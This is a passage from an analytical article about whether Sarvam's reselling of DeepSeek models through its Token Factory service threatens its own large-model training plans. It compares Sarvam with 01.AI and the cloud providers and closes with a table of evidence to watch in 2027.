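When the bank moves its loan summaries from Sarvam 105B to DeepSeek, Sarvam's income per request rises from ₹0.17 to ₹0.27. The company can therefore lose customers for its own model while its revenue grows. Rising revenue would be poor evidence for the founders' prediction without a breakdown by model.

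The switch may also help Sarvam's research a little, because its default terms let it train its own models on some customers' DeepSeek prompts and outputs. But enterprise customers, who probably send most of the traffic, are exempt.

It is harder to tell whether hosting takes engineers away from training. A year before the launch, Kumar told Mint that it was "hard to quantify" how the company divided its effort between models and applications, and hosting now needs the same people too. Recent appointments are mixed evidence. In July Sarvam brought in Devendra Singh Chaplot, an AI researcher in California, to advise on its next models, and in November it hired a former Google Cloud executive to run sales. That month it also released Prism, a small specialised model of its own. In March, Business Today reported, Kumar described the company as "setting technical rather than financial goals",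 but Token Factory gives it a strong reason to set financial ones.

Other companies' experience doesn't settle the question. The closest warning is 01.AI, a Chinese startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. It trained well-regarded open models, then in early 2025 gave up training very large ones and built its business products on DeepSeek's. But 01.AI turned to DeepSeek because it could no longer afford to keep up, so reselling didn't cause its retreat. Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' models while training their own, but they pay for the training with large profits from other businesses. Sarvam has no such profits, and it has little time. It already sells DeepSeek V4 Pro by arrangement, and that model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang. Sarvam's planned model will therefore compete with a larger Chinese one in its own catalogue from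 the day of its release.

Both predictions could come true, for different companies. The government has backed 12 proposals for large Indian language models, but none of the eight general-purpose models in Token Factory comes from another Indian laboratory. Selling cheap DeepSeek tokens might strengthen Sarvam while taking customers from the other Indian laboratories.

### Evidence to look for in 2027

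| What to watch | Would favour the founders' prediction | Would favour displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The trillion-parameter model, probably due by February | Sarvam releases it, and independent testers place it near the Chinese models | Sarvam drops the plan, or bases the model on somebody else's weights |
| Tokens served by each model | Use of Sarvam's own models grows along with DeepSeek's | DeepSeek's use grows while Sarvam 105B's shrinks |
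| DeepSeek's price after the introductory offer ends on 31 December | Sarvam raises it and keeps its customers | Sarvam can't raise it without losing them |
| Accounts for the year to March 2027 | Hosting makes a profit, and spending on training rises | Revenue rises, but new spending goes mostly into serving |
| Sarvam's advice to developers | It recommends its own model for coding again | It recommends foreign models for more kinds of work |

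A short delay to the trillion-parameter model would be weak evidence, since Sarvam's last large model was also late. The token figures would be the most useful evidence, and Sarvam could publish them at any time. The accounts will take longer, because Indian companies usually file them several months after the financial year ends. They will also cover only about four and a half months of Token Factory's public operation.
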